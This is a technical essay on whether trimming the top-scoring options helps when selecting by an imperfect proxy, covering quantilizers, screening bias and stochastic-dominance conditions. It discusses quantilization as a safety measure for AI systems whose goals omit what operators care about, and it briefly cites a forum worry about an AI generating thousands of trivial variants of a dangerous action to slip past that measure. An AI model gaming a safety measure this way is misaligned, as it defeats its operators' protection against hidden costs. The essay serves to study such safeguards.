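# When leaving out the highest-scoring actions raises expected value

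## Choosing by an imperfect score and leaving out the top

Decision-makers usually rank their options by estimated value, because they cannot see the real value until they have chosen. The obvious rule is to take the option with the highest estimate. Another proposal is to choose from near the top of the ranking but leave out the very top, on the grounds that the highest estimates are the most likely to be badly wrong. Whether this raises or lowers expected value depends on how estimates and real values vary together.

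Suppose a foundation can fund one of 1,000 candidate plans, and an analyst has estimated the benefit of each. The foundation cares about a plan's true value, V, which is the benefit the plan would really bring, but it has only the analyst's estimate, the proxy score, U. The error is U − V, so a positive error means that the score is too high. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives similar examples, in which people measure test scores when they care about education, steps when they care about health, and GDP when they care about welfare. Errors can arise because the analyst misjudges some costs, at random and in both directions, or because the score leaves out something that matters. Neth studies simplified measures of the second kind, which track only some of the features that make an outcome good.

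The base distribution is the distribution from which candidate plans are drawn before anyone selects among them. On the foundation's list every plan counts equally, so each has a chance of 1 in 1,000. Elsewhere the weights may differ. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of work by Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher Jessica Taylor, mentions weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. Without a base distribution, "the top 1%" has no definite meaning. If one applicant submitted the same plan fifty times with small changes of wording, and every copy counted in full, the copies could fill half of the top tenth. A commenter on *Explained simply*, an introduction to Taylor's idea on the discussion forum LessWrong, raised this worry about an AI system that generates thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action. The reply was that the system has to sample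 from a model of what trusted people would do, and that this model gives little weight to variants such people would not produce.

### Four policies

The foundation could fund the highest-scoring plan, or it could use top-q selection, which picks at random, in base-distribution proportions, from the fraction q of plans with the highest scores. With q at 10%, it picks one of the 100 highest-scoring plans at random. Taylor called an agent that chooses this way a quantilizer, and proposed it for AI systems whose stated goal may omit something their operators care about. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the policy reproduces the base distribution when q is 100% and approaches always choosing the highest-scoring option as q shrinks towards zero.

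Trimming excludes the highest-scoring fraction t of all actions and picks at random from the rest of the top fraction q. With q at 10% and t at 1%, the foundation excludes the ten highest-scoring plans and picks at random from the next ninety, which lie between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The foundation could also skip the random draw and take the plan at one fixed percentile, such as the eleventh-ranked plan, just below the top 1%.

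| Policy | Ranks it can choose | Chance of each such plan | Multiple of the base chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Top-10% selection | 1 to 100 | 1/100 | 10 |
| Trimmed band, 90th to 99th percentile | 11 to 100 | 1/90 | 11.1 |
| Fixed percentile | 11 | 1 | 1,000 |

The last column matters if plans have costs that the score ignores. A policy that makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution cannot raise the expected cost above ten times its base level, which is the protection MIRI describes for top-10% selection. Trimming raises the limit slightly, to 11.1 times. Taking the eleventh plan removes almost all of the protection, because the foundation still chooses a single plan with certainty, just as it would by taking the highest score. Leaving out the top and choosing at random are therefore separate precautions that need separate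 arguments.

### Three claims about the highest scores

People who distrust the highest scores may mean that these scores overstate the plans' value, that they carry little information about it, or that the plans are worse than lower-scoring ones. These claims are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences for trimming.

Suppose the foundation's ten highest-scoring plans have an average score of 100 and the next ninety average 70. The table gives three possibilities for the plans' true values, using invented figures.

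| What is true of the scores | Average V, top ten | Average V, next ninety | Expected V, top-10% selection | Expected V, trimmed band | Effect of trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high, but the order is sound | 60 | 45 | 46.5 | 45 | −1.5 |
| No information within the top 10% | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Top ten worse than the rest | 20 | 45 | 42.5 | 45 | +2.5 |

In the first row, the scores of the top ten plans are too high by 40 points on average, and those of the next ninety by 25. The top ten are still the best plans to fund, so a foundation that leaves them out will be less disappointed but will also get less value. Some overstatement is normal when someone picks the highest of several noisy estimates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces an illustration by James Smith and Robert Winkler in which three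 alternatives all have a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. Whoever picks it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, but no other pick would have been better because all three have the same true value.

A weakly informative score is a different problem. *Why the tails come apart* collects cases in which the people who score highest on a predictor do not perform best on the outcome. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average player in the National Basketball Association (NBA) but do not play in it, and the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time. These cases do not show that height or a fast serve is a handicap. A scout who knew only the heights of a group of men would still have reason to start with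 the tallest. Similarly, the foundation's top-scoring plan may have only a 5% chance of being the best of the thousand, while every other plan has a smaller chance. Even in the extreme case of the second row, where differences in score within the top tenth mean nothing, trimming does not change the expected value.

Only the third row gives a reason to trim, and it requires the plans at the top to be worse, on average, than those just below them. This can happen even when the assessments have no systematic bias. *A Bias of Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) shows that when a decision-maker accepts whatever passes a threshold on a noisy but unbiased assessment, a stricter threshold can lower the average expected value of what gets through. Most of the top plans can still be good. Nine of the top ten could have a true value of 60, better than the average of the band below, while the tenth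 has a value of −340. Their average is then 20, as in the table, so trimming raises expected value even though it discards nine good plans along with the bad one.

Whether an outcome is worse also depends on what it is compared with. In a small example of Neth's, value is the sum of two goods, happiness and beauty, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. The proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy yields a true value of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts with 3 units of each good and a small gain for someone who starts with 2 of each. In either case, it falls short of the best attainable total, about 6.6. The foundation has already decided to draw from the top tenth, so when it considers trimming, it needs to know how the plans it would strike out compare with the plans it would keep, rather than how either group compares with the starting point or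 the ideal.

### The question on LessWrong

On 15 May 2023, the LessWrong user Alex_Altair asked, "Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?" (author and date as listed in GreaterWrong's *Mild Optimization*, an index of posts on restrained forms of optimisation). A quantilizer is meant to avoid the extreme results of maximising, yet one that draws at random from the top 10% of actions still picks from the highest-scoring 1% one time in ten. Why not draw only from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or skip the random draw and take the action at the 99th?

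AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent*, an undated answer on a question-and-answer site about AI safety, says that trimming would probably make a system safer if the system had a sensible utility function and a good base distribution. It adds that there is no provable guarantee, and that a proof would probably need many extra assumptions about the utility function, the distribution of actions, or both. This must mean that there is no guarantee of improvement, since a trimmed band does have a limit on hidden costs (11.1 in the table of policies). Taylor's untrimmed version has the best guaranteed limit on hidden costs when nothing else is known about them. The judgement that trimming would probably help therefore rests on a belief about where the bad actions are, for which AISafety.info offers no evidence.

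In the comments under *Explained simply*, one commenter suggested that it might be better to sample between the 85th and 95th percentiles than from the top 10%, since the highest-scoring actions are often not the best ones. That reason alone is not enough, because even if the score is a weak guide to value at the top, avoiding the top may not raise expected value. Another commenter doubted that a lower band would help much in practice, because they expected it to contain bad actions too in most cases. If bad actions are about as common at the 90th percentile as at the 99.9th, trimming the top discards high scores without making the choice safer. The case for trimming is much better if the disasters are almost entirely in the top fraction of a percent.

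### Expected value under which probabilities?

"True expected value" is an average weighted by two kinds of probabilities. The foundation knows exactly the probabilities in the lottery it runs over its plans, but it may know much less about the probabilities of the true values behind the scores.

Suppose first that the foundation knows the probability p that the top ten include the disaster, as in the third row of the table of true values. Otherwise, the order of the scores is sound, as in the first row. Trimming then changes the expected value by 2.5p − 1.5(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 37.5%. The foundation also has no reason to hold a lottery over the whole top tenth, because it does best to choose among the top ten when p is below 37.5% and among the other ninety when p is above it. Fischer and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *AISC team report*, a write-up from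 the research programme AI Safety Camp, that a chooser with well-calibrated beliefs about true value always does best by maximising expected value under those beliefs. Such a chooser may pass over the highest score when the calculation favours it, but does not follow a standing rule to do so.

Beliefs can also be definite and wrong. If the foundation puts p at 20% when the right figure is 50%, it calculates that trimming would lower expected value by 0.7 and keeps the top ten, although trimming would in fact raise expected value by 0.5. Fischer and colleagues observe that an expected value computed from mistaken beliefs is itself only a proxy, and that maximising it brings back the problem the calculation was supposed to remove. A habit of trimming could help this foundation, but it would need a reason from outside its own calculations to adopt one, such as a record of how its top-scoring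 plans turned out in the past.

Lastly, the foundation may have no probabilities it is willing to use. It then needs another rule, such as choosing the policy with the highest expected value in the worst case. For example, it may know that one of the 100 highest-scoring plans could be the disaster, 400 points worse than it would otherwise be, but have no idea which. Top-10% selection has an expected value of 42.5 wherever the disaster lies. The trimmed band has an expected value of 45 if the disaster is among the ten plans it excludes, but only about 40.6 if it is among the ninety that remain. The untrimmed policy therefore has the better worst case. If the foundation knew that only the top ten could include the disaster, the trimmed policy would be better, with 45 against 42.5.

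The best policy therefore depends a good deal on what the chooser can rule out, even where probabilities are missing. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, finds the same in a more general setting. If the chooser knows only a limit on the average gap between score and true value across the base distribution, untrimmed top-q selection always has the best worst case. If the limit is instead on how improbable the true values may be, on average, under the chooser's own estimates, the best policy sometimes cuts off the upper end, where the estimates are too noisy.

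## The exact test: is the removed slice worse than what remains?

A chooser who has probabilities for the true values behind the scores can settle the question of trimming with one comparison. Let a be the mean true value of the slice that trimming removes, which is the highest-scoring fraction t. Let b be the mean true value of the band that remains, between fraction t and fraction q. A random pick from the whole top fraction q lands in the slice with probability t/q and in the band otherwise, so its expected true value is

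(t/q)a + (1 − t/q)b.

The trimmed policy always picks from the band, and its expected value is b. The gain from trimming is the difference between the two:

b − [(t/q)a + (1 − t/q)b] = (t/q)(b − a).

Trimming therefore helps exactly when a is less than b. The foundation's top ten plans averaged 20 and the next ninety averaged 45. Since t/q was one tenth, the formula gives 0.1 × (45 − 20) = 2.5, which matches the earlier table.

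The derivation holds for distributions of any shape, whether or not errors are independent of true values, and it does not involve the size of the errors. Adding 50 points to every score, for example, would raise every error by 50 but leave the order of the plans, and therefore a and b, unchanged. The ratio t/q also limits the gain. If the top 1% of actions are worth 100 less than the rest of the top half, removing them from a random pick over the top half adds only 2 to the expected value.

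### Exact scores and thresholds

Two curves help apply the test. The conditional mean curve, m(u), is the expected true value of an action whose score is exactly u. The threshold average, π(c), is the expected true value of an action whose score is at least c. It therefore equals the average of m over all scores from c upwards, weighted by how common each score is.

Suppose the top fraction q begins at one score and the smaller top fraction t begins at a higher one. Then a, the mean of the removed slice, is π at the higher threshold, and the expected value of untrimmed selection is π at the lower threshold. The untrimmed value is a weighted average of a and b, so a is below b exactly when π falls from the lower threshold to the higher one. Economists call such a fall a screening bias. Trimming therefore raises expected value for some choice of q and t if and only if there is a screening bias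 somewhere in the scores. Lagziel and Lehrer proved that, for any bounded distribution of true values, some unbiased error produces a screening bias. One of their proofs uses the same condition, that a bias arises if and only if the elements between two thresholds are better on average than those above the higher one.

Medical statisticians plot nearly the same curve when they test whether a score identifies the patients who gain most from a treatment. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, define the "targeting operator characteristic" as the mean benefit among the top-ranked fraction of patients minus the mean benefit among all patients. *Direct Learning of Treatment-Benefit Rankings for Restricted Mean Survival Time* (2026) calls this difference "top-q enrichment". The overall mean cancels between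 any two points on the curve, so trimming helps exactly when the curve is lower at t than at q. A positive value at t shows only that the top-ranked patients benefit more than the average patient, whereas trimming depends on how they compare with the patients ranked just below them.

If m never falls as the score rises, π never falls either, as Yadlowsky and colleagues note, and trimming cannot help. The converse fails, because m can fall without π falling. Raising the threshold past a given score discards the actions with that score, which lowers the group's average only if those actions were better on average than the actions scoring above them. A dip in m among mediocre scores usually does not meet that condition. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, needed an extra construction to get from one kind of reversal to the other. Heinsalu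 started with a score on which an exact higher value can be worse news than a lower one, then built a second score for which passing a level carries the same information as hitting that level exactly on the first.

### The journal editor

Lagziel and Lehrer illustrate the bias with a journal editor who sees only referees' grades. Of the submitted papers, 10% have a true grade of C+, 40% B−, 40% B+ and 10% A−. Referees grade a paper correctly with probability 0.8, and two grades too high or two grades too low with probability 0.1 each. Their errors are symmetric and don't depend on the paper's quality.

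The table shows the calculation for the example. Each grade step counts as one unit and B+ is zero, so A− is worth 1 and B− is worth −2.

| Referees' grade | Share of papers | True grades behind it | m | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 1% | A− | 1 | 1 |
| A | 4% | B+ | 0 | 0.20 |
| A− | 8% | A− | 1 | 0.69 |
| B+ | 36% | 32% B+, 4% B− | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| B | 2% | 1% A−, 1% C+ | −1 | −0.02 |
| B− | 36% | 32% B−, 4% B+ | −1.78 | −0.75 |
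| C+ | 8% | C+ | −3 | −0.94 |
| C | 4% | B− | −2 | −0.98 |
| C− | 1% | C+ | −3 | −1.00 |

No paper truly deserves an A, so every A is an overrated B+. Every A− is correct, because only a true B or a true A+ could receive that grade by mistake, and there are none. An editor who publishes papers graded A or better takes the top 5%, whose true grades average 0.2, barely above B+. Publishing the A− papers too extends this to the top 13% and raises the average to 0.69. This happens because there are four times as many B+ papers as A− papers, so the same error rate pushes up four B+ papers for every A− paper.

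Now suppose the editor picks one paper at random from the top 13%. The top 5% average 0.2, and the rest, the A− papers, average 1. Removing the top 5% raises the expected value from 0.69 to 1. This gain of 0.31 is 5/13 of the 0.8 difference between the two averages. Other cuts give different results.

| Top fraction q | Removed slice t | Mean of slice, a | Mean of band, b | Gain from trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
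| 13% | 5% | 0.20 | 1.00 | +0.31 |
| 13% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| 5% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 49% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Removing only the top 1% is a mistake, because the A+ papers are good again, each being a true A− that a referee overrated. The cut has to be deep enough to remove a fair number of the A papers. With q at 13% and random choice among equal grades, trimming raises expected value once t passes about 1.4%. The cut in the last row removes the same 5% of papers as the one in the first but loses value, because most of the wider band consists of B+ papers, which are slightly worse on average than the papers removed. Whether to remove a slice of top scorers therefore depends on how it compares with the particular band below it.

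The dip in m at the lower end of the grade table gives no reason to trim. Papers graded C are underrated B− papers, so they are better than papers graded C+. But π keeps rising there, because C papers are still much worse than the average of everything graded above them.

The editor's best rule is to accept papers graded A− or A+ and skip those graded A, rather than to use a trimmed band. Lagziel and Lehrer point out that this rule beats accepting everything from A− up. It gives the same average as accepting only A− papers, 1, and publishes 9% of the papers instead of 8%.

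More accurate refereeing would also solve the problem. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that if a selector always takes the same fraction of candidates, shrinking all the errors by the same factor cannot lower the average true value of those selected. If the referees' mistakes were one grade instead of two, the top 5% would average 0.73 rather than 0.2, and the top 13% would still average 0.69. The rest of the top 13% would then average 0.67, slightly less than the top 5%, so removing the top 5% would cause a small loss.

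### The policy that trimming replaces

All these gains are relative to a random pick from the whole top fraction. Someone who would otherwise pick the highest-scoring action has to compare b with that action's expected true value, and may get the opposite answer.

Suppose that one true A+ paper joins every hundred submissions and that referees always grade it correctly. Papers graded A+ then average 2 in value, since half are true A+ papers worth 3 and half are overrated A− papers worth 1. The six papers graded A or better average 0.67, while the eight graded A− still average 1. Removing the six raises the expected value of a random pick from the top fourteen from 0.86 to 1. But an editor who picks a paper with the highest grade can expect 2 before trimming and only 1 after it. The bias survives the addition of accurately graded top papers, as Lagziel and Lehrer remark, but only if the addition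 is small. With a second true A+ paper per hundred, the papers graded A or better and those graded A− both average 1, so trimming gains nothing.

Changing the comparison can also make trimming look better. If each of the foundation's top ten plans is equally likely to be the disaster, the highest-scoring plan has an expected value of 20. Moving to the trimmed band gains 25 for a foundation that would have funded that plan. It gains only 2.5 for one that would have drawn from the whole top tenth, because nine in ten of those draws already come from the band. Much of the intuitive appeal of trimming may come from picturing the first foundation, although a quantilizer resembles the second.

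A foundation that funds one plan needs to consider only the average, but an editor who fills a whole journal may also care about the total. Skipping the A grades raises the average true grade from 0.69 to 1 but cuts the number of papers from thirteen to nine per hundred. If every paper better than a B is worth printing, each of the four skipped papers would have added one unit above that standard, so the journal loses four units in total. Lu and Smits separate these two measures for the same reason. They find that noisier assessments can raise the average value of the candidates who pass a fixed threshold even as the total value above the threshold falls. With independent, normally distributed errors, this can happen only if more than about 80% of candidates would have passed without any noise.

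### When the chooser knows the curve

A chooser who knows m does not need to draw at random from a band. For any band, the expected value of a random draw is a weighted average of m over the scores in it, so at least one of those scores is worth as much as the draw or more.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, makes the same argument that, when the probabilities are known, randomising can tie with the best option but never beat it. The argument assumes that the state of the world does not depend on how the chooser decides, so it fails in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns the player's strategy before moving. A chooser who doesn't know the probabilities may also have a reason to randomise, as protection against unknown errors.

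This supports the suggestion on LessWrong of taking the action at a fixed percentile. In a large pool, each percentile corresponds to a definite score, so a chooser who knows m, the expected true value at each score, should take an action at the score where m is highest. Because m already includes every cost, it doesn't matter here that this method gives no protection against costs the score ignores.

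The best percentile need not be the 99th, however, or anywhere near it. When score and true value have a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, it is the very top. *Concomitant* is the statisticians' term for the true value that belongs to the action at a given rank, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates the standard formula for its expected value in the normal case:

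expected V at a rank = mean of V + (correlation) × (standard deviation of V) × (expected standardised score at that rank).

Each rank is then worth more than the one below it. The *AISC team report* describes a simulated case at the other extreme, in which errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. In that case, m falls over some intermediate scores as well as at the high end, so cutting off the top would leave the bad stretches at intermediate scores in place.

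Lagziel and Lehrer give an example in which even the best threshold captures only half the value that could be gained by using the score. True values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and every score is wrong by exactly 0.5, upwards or downwards with equal probability. A score of 0.1 can come only from a true value of −0.4, since the alternative, 0.6, is out of range. Likewise, a score of −0.1 can come only from a true value of 0.4. Someone who knows how the errors work can therefore recover every true value and accept only the positive ones, which have scores from −0.5 to 0 and from 0.5 to 1. This yields an average of 1/8 per candidate considered. The best single threshold yields 1/16, and the natural threshold of zero yields 0.

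A fixed percentile of the pool is also different from a fixed rank on a short list. Suppose the editor can accept one of ten submissions, drawn independently from the original pool. Taking the paper with the highest grade gives an expected true value of 0.39. Taking the second-ranked paper instead gives only 0.14, because that paper has a B+ about 61% of the time. If the editor takes the paper whose grade has the highest m, the expected value is 0.55. That editor passes over the top-ranked paper only when it has an A and another paper has an A−, which happens about one time in six.

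Both the fixed percentile and the lookup rule depend on getting m right, and a small error can greatly reduce the expected value. An editor who aims for the best grade but places it one step too high will choose a paper with an A, which has an expected value of 0. A random pick from the top 13% requires no knowledge of the curve and has an expected value of 0.69.

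## Stochastic-dominance conditions that rule trimming out

A chooser who does not know the curve m may still know enough about its shape to rule trimming out. For example, an analyst may be sure that a higher score is always better news about a plan without knowing how much better. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, warns that inferring better news from a higher score seems natural for test marks or product reviews but requires assumptions about the joint distribution of score and quality. Economists and statisticians have studied several such assumptions, and some that sound sufficient to rule trimming out still allow it to help.

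### Two ways for one distribution to be better than another

One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level. Suppose the foundation's plans with scores of 80 and 60 have these true values:

| | Worth 0 | Worth 50 | Worth 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 80 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 65 |
| Score 60 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 45 |

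A plan with a score of 80 has an 80% chance of being worth at least 50 and a 50% chance of being worth 100. For a plan with a score of 60, those chances are 60% and 30%. The higher-scoring plan therefore dominates, and everyone who prefers more true value to less will prefer it, whether they are cautious, reckless or interested only in plans worth 100. Formally, the dominant distribution has at least as high an expected utility for every increasing utility function, where a utility function converts true value into how much the chooser cares about it.

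Second-order stochastic dominance requires only that every chooser with increasing, concave utility find one plan at least as good as the other. Concave means that each extra unit of value adds no more utility than the one before, so these choosers never prefer a gamble to receiving its average value for certain. For example, a plan with a certain value of 50 second-order dominates a plan that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, because both average 50 and the gamble is riskier. Neither plan first-order dominates the other, because the certain plan has the better chance of reaching 50 and the gamble has the better chance of reaching 100.

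### Five conditions, from strong to weak

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Monotone likelihood ratio property | Any gain from trimming, for every increasing utility and every base distribution |
| The distribution of V given U = u rises with u in the first-order sense | Any gain from swapping higher-scoring actions for lower-scoring ones, for every increasing utility |
| m(u) never falls as u rises | Any gain in expected value from such a swap |
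| π(c) never falls as c rises | Any gain in expected value from removing the top slice |
| Positive correlation between score and true value | Nothing |

Each condition implies those below it, except that a completely uninformative score satisfies the first four but has zero correlation. No condition implies the one above it.

The monotone likelihood ratio property concerns how often plans of different true values receive each score. Take any two true values, v and a lower one v′. The property holds if the ratio

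(chance of score u given v) / (chance of score u given v′)

never falls as u rises. By Bayes' rule, seeing a score multiplies the odds of v against v′ by this ratio. A higher score therefore moves the odds at least as far towards the better value, whatever they were beforehand.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called one observation more favourable than another if it leads to a strictly dominant distribution of true value from every base distribution in which the value is uncertain. He proved that higher scores are always more favourable than lower ones if and only if the likelihood ratio strictly rises with the score.

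To see why the condition is sufficient, pick any level k and compare a score u with a lower score u′. For every value v above k and every value v′ at or below it, the condition gives

f(u | v) f(u′ | v′) > f(u′ | v) f(u | v′),

where f(u | v) is the chance of score u given true value v. Multiply both sides by the shares of v and v′ in the base distribution, and add up over all such pairs. The result is that the odds of a true value above k are higher after u than after u′. Since k could be any level, u gives the dominant distribution. The condition is also necessary. If it fails for some pair of values, a base distribution that contains only those two values, in equal shares, is one in which the higher score does not raise the odds of the better value. A related result, from Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, is that any bounded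 base distribution allows errors that make a lower score dominate a higher one.

Milgrom extended the theorem from exact scores to ranges of scores. One range is more favourable than another if neither of its ends is lower and at least one is higher. The full top 10% has the same lower end as the band from the 90th to the 99th percentile, but a higher upper end. Under the strict property, the full top 10% is therefore better for every increasing utility. Liang notes that the property holds whenever the errors are independent of true value and have a log-concave density, such as a normal density.

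### Scores that work only in one pool

The next condition is that the distribution of V increases with the exact score in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Statisticians call this positive regression dependence, which Lehmann (1966) set out in *Some Concepts of Dependence*. *Weak comonotonicity* (2018) gives the equivalent definition that the expected value of every non-decreasing function of V is non-decreasing in the score. Trimming therefore cannot raise expected utility for any increasing utility function, as under the likelihood ratio property, but this is guaranteed only in the pool where the condition holds.

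Suppose 200 plans receive one of two scores, 100 plans each:

| | Worth 0 | Worth 50 | Worth 100 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Lower score | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The higher score dominates because 80 of its plans are worth at least 50 and 40 are worth 100, compared with 50 and 30 plans for the lower score. Although the score separates worthless plans from the rest well, the likelihood ratio property fails because two-thirds of the plans worth 50 received the higher score, compared with only 57% of those worth 100.

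Now suppose a preliminary check removes every worthless plan before the foundation chooses. The remaining high scorers have an average value of 75, and the remaining low scorers have an average value of 80. Excluding the high scorers would have lowered the expected value of a random pick from 50 to 40 in the original pool, but after the check it raises the expected value from 76.9 to 80. Evidence that high scorers did better in one pool is therefore not enough to decide whether to trim another, even when the scoring method is the same.

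### When only the average rises

Positive regression dependence implies that m never falls, as *Copula-based piecewise regression* (2017) states. The converse is false. Suppose plans with a higher score have a 60% chance of being worth 100 and are otherwise worth nothing, while plans with a lower score are always worth 50. Then m rises from 50 to 60 with the score, so a foundation that cares about expected value should take the higher score. But a cautious foundation whose utility is the square root of true value expects a utility of 6 from the higher score and about 7.1 from the lower one, so trimming helps it.

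If only expected value matters, a non-decreasing m is enough to rule out trimming. *A Comparison of Noisy Signals in Screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2019) considers a chooser who must accept a fixed share of the candidates. The best rule is to accept candidates whose scores have the highest m until the share is full. If m never falls as the score rises, accepting the highest-scoring candidates follows this rule, and no other selection of the same size has a higher expected average value.

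The condition on π is weaker still. Esary and Proschan (1967), in *Relationships Among Some Notions of Bivariate Dependence*, give an example where it holds but the condition on m does not. Applied to the foundation's plans, the example has four equally common scores, and each plan either succeeds or fails.

| Score | Success rate, m | Success rate at this score or above, π | π if the top score's rate is 50% |
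|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 53.3% |
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 50% |

In the original example, m dips at score 3 but π never falls as the threshold rises, so removing the top slice cannot help. A foundation that wants to fund half the plans could still do better by choosing scores 2 and 4, which together have a success rate of 65%, than by taking the top half, scores 3 and 4, which has a rate of 60%. This would be skipping a middle group rather than trimming.

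Esary and Proschan also study a version of the condition on π that covers the whole distribution. True value is "right tail increasing" in the score if the chance of exceeding any given level, among actions above a threshold, never falls as the threshold rises. They show that this is equivalent to requiring that actions above an upper threshold (the removed slice) be at least as likely to exceed every level as actions between that threshold and a lower one (the remaining band). Trimming therefore never helps anyone with an increasing utility exactly when the right-tail condition holds, just as it never raises expected value exactly when π is non-decreasing.

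### Why correlation is not enough

If π never falls, the average above every threshold is at least the overall average. *Revisiting Gruss's inequality* (2010) calls this weaker property positive quadrant dependence in expectation. It guarantees that the covariance is not negative, but trimming can still help. In the last column of the table, another of Esary and Proschan's variations, the success rate at the top score is 50% instead of 70%. The average above each threshold is still at least the overall 50%, and score and success are still positively correlated. But a random pick from the top three scores succeeds 53.3% of the time, and removing the top two raises this to 60%.

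The correlation in that example is only about 0.04, but trimming can also help when the correlation is strong, because correlation is measured over the whole pool and the effect of trimming depends on the few plans with the highest scores. In the journal editor's case, the correlation between referees' grades and true grades is 0.82, and removing the top 5% of papers from the top 13% still raises the average. For a more extreme case, suppose 1,000 plans have true values of 1 to 1,000, and every score is exactly right except that the worst plan receives a score of 1,001. The correlation is 0.994, but removing the worst plan from the top 100 raises the expected value of a random pick by 9.5.

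Stronger forms of overall dependence fail too. Two variables are associated if any two quantities that never fall as either variable rises have a non-negative covariance. One of Esary and Proschan's examples of association fits eight plans, with values filled in here:

| Score | True values | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100, 100, 0 | 66.7 |
| Middle | 80, 80 | 80 |
| Low | 100, 0, 0 | 33.3 |

A random pick from the high and middle scores has an expected value of 72, and removing the high scorers raises it to 80.

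The normal distribution may explain why correlation seems sufficient. *Statistical dependence* (2018), a survey, notes that a pair with a joint normal distribution satisfies the likelihood ratio condition whenever the correlation is at least zero, so a positive correlation guarantees all the stronger conditions. Someone who checks only the correlation is relying on joint normality for those other conditions.

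### When a threshold is the best rule

In *A Bias of Screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer prove a theorem about a slightly different choice, in which the foundation can fund as many plans as it likes instead of picking one at random. Each funded plan brings a utility that depends on its true value and may be negative, and each rejected plan brings zero. The foundation should then fund plans with scores at which expected utility is positive and reject those with scores at which it is negative. A threshold rule accepts every plan above some score and none below it.

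Let A and B be sets of scores that each occur with positive probability, with every score in A above every score in B. Under the theorem, the optimal rule is a threshold for every increasing utility if and only if, for all such A and B, the distribution of V given a score in A first-order dominates its distribution given a score in B. This condition amounts to positive regression dependence, because the distribution of V given a set of scores is a mixture of its distributions given each exact score.

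For one direction of the proof, suppose that higher sets always dominate but some optimal rule accepts a set B and rejects a higher set A. Because the rule is optimal, B's expected utility is at least zero and A's is at most zero. Dominance means that A's expected utility is at least as high as B's, so both must be exactly zero. Lagziel and Lehrer treat the expected utility of a rejected set as strictly negative, which contradicts this and completes this half of the proof.

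Conversely, suppose that some higher set A does not dominate a lower set B. Then some increasing utility u has a higher expectation on B than on A. Choose a number c between the two expectations and replace u with u − c, which is still increasing but has a positive expectation on B and a negative one on A. The best rule accepts at least some scores in B and rejects at least some of the higher scores in A, so it cannot be a threshold. We can interpret c as the utility given up by funding a plan. In the square-root example, a foundation that gives up 6.5 units of utility per plan should fund the plans with the lower score, which bring 7.1, and reject those with the higher score, which bring 6.

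The exact tie in the first half matters because, as Heinsalu points out, the theorem implicitly requires strictly increasing utilities and strict dominance. If the score carries no information over some range and the expected utility there is zero, the foundation is indifferent about every plan in the range. It could accept only alternate stretches of scores, and that rule would be optimal without being a threshold. The same can happen if utility is zero over a whole range of true values. With ties allowed, the theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal rule is a threshold. The foundation then loses nothing by considering only threshold rules, though other rules may do equally well.

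When the dominance condition holds, the removed slice dominates the remaining band, so no one with an increasing utility gains from trimming. When it fails, trimming the top may still be a mistake. In the example with success rates of 40%, 60%, 50% and 70%, a foundation that needs a success rate of at least 55% to cover its costs should accept scores 2 and 4, a rule that is not a threshold but still keeps the top score. Some choosers do best with a threshold regardless of how informative the scores are. If every plan has positive utility, for example, the foundation should set its threshold low enough to accept them all.

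### Choosers who dislike risk

A second version of the theorem covers increasing, concave utilities. The optimal rule is a threshold for all of them if and only if higher sets of scores second-order dominate lower ones. This condition is easier to satisfy than the first-order one. Suppose a plan with a high score is certainly worth 55, and a plan with a low score is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. No risk-averse foundation would reject the high-scoring plan and accept the low-scoring one. A foundation that values only plans worth 100 might, so first-order dominance fails.

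The second-order condition still requires more than a rising average. In the square-root example, the average rose from 50 to 60, but the risk rose so much that a cautious foundation preferred the lower score. A risk-averse chooser can therefore have a reason to trim even when someone who cares only about expected value does not.

A risk-averse chooser needs only second-order dominance, which is weaker than first-order dominance, but a guarantee that covers every base distribution still requires the likelihood ratio condition. The condition is necessary because of cases with only two possible true values. Milgrom observes that the two kinds of dominance are the same in those cases, since one distribution can be better than the other only by giving the higher value a higher probability.

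### Accepting two separate ranges of scores

The earlier example, with true values between −0.5 and 0.5 and every score wrong by exactly 0.5, shows how badly a threshold can do when dominance fails. The scores fall into four equally common ranges.

| Score | True values behind it | Mean | Value added per candidate if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | +1/16 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 | −1/16 |
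| −0.5 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | +1/16 |
| −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.25 | −1/16 |

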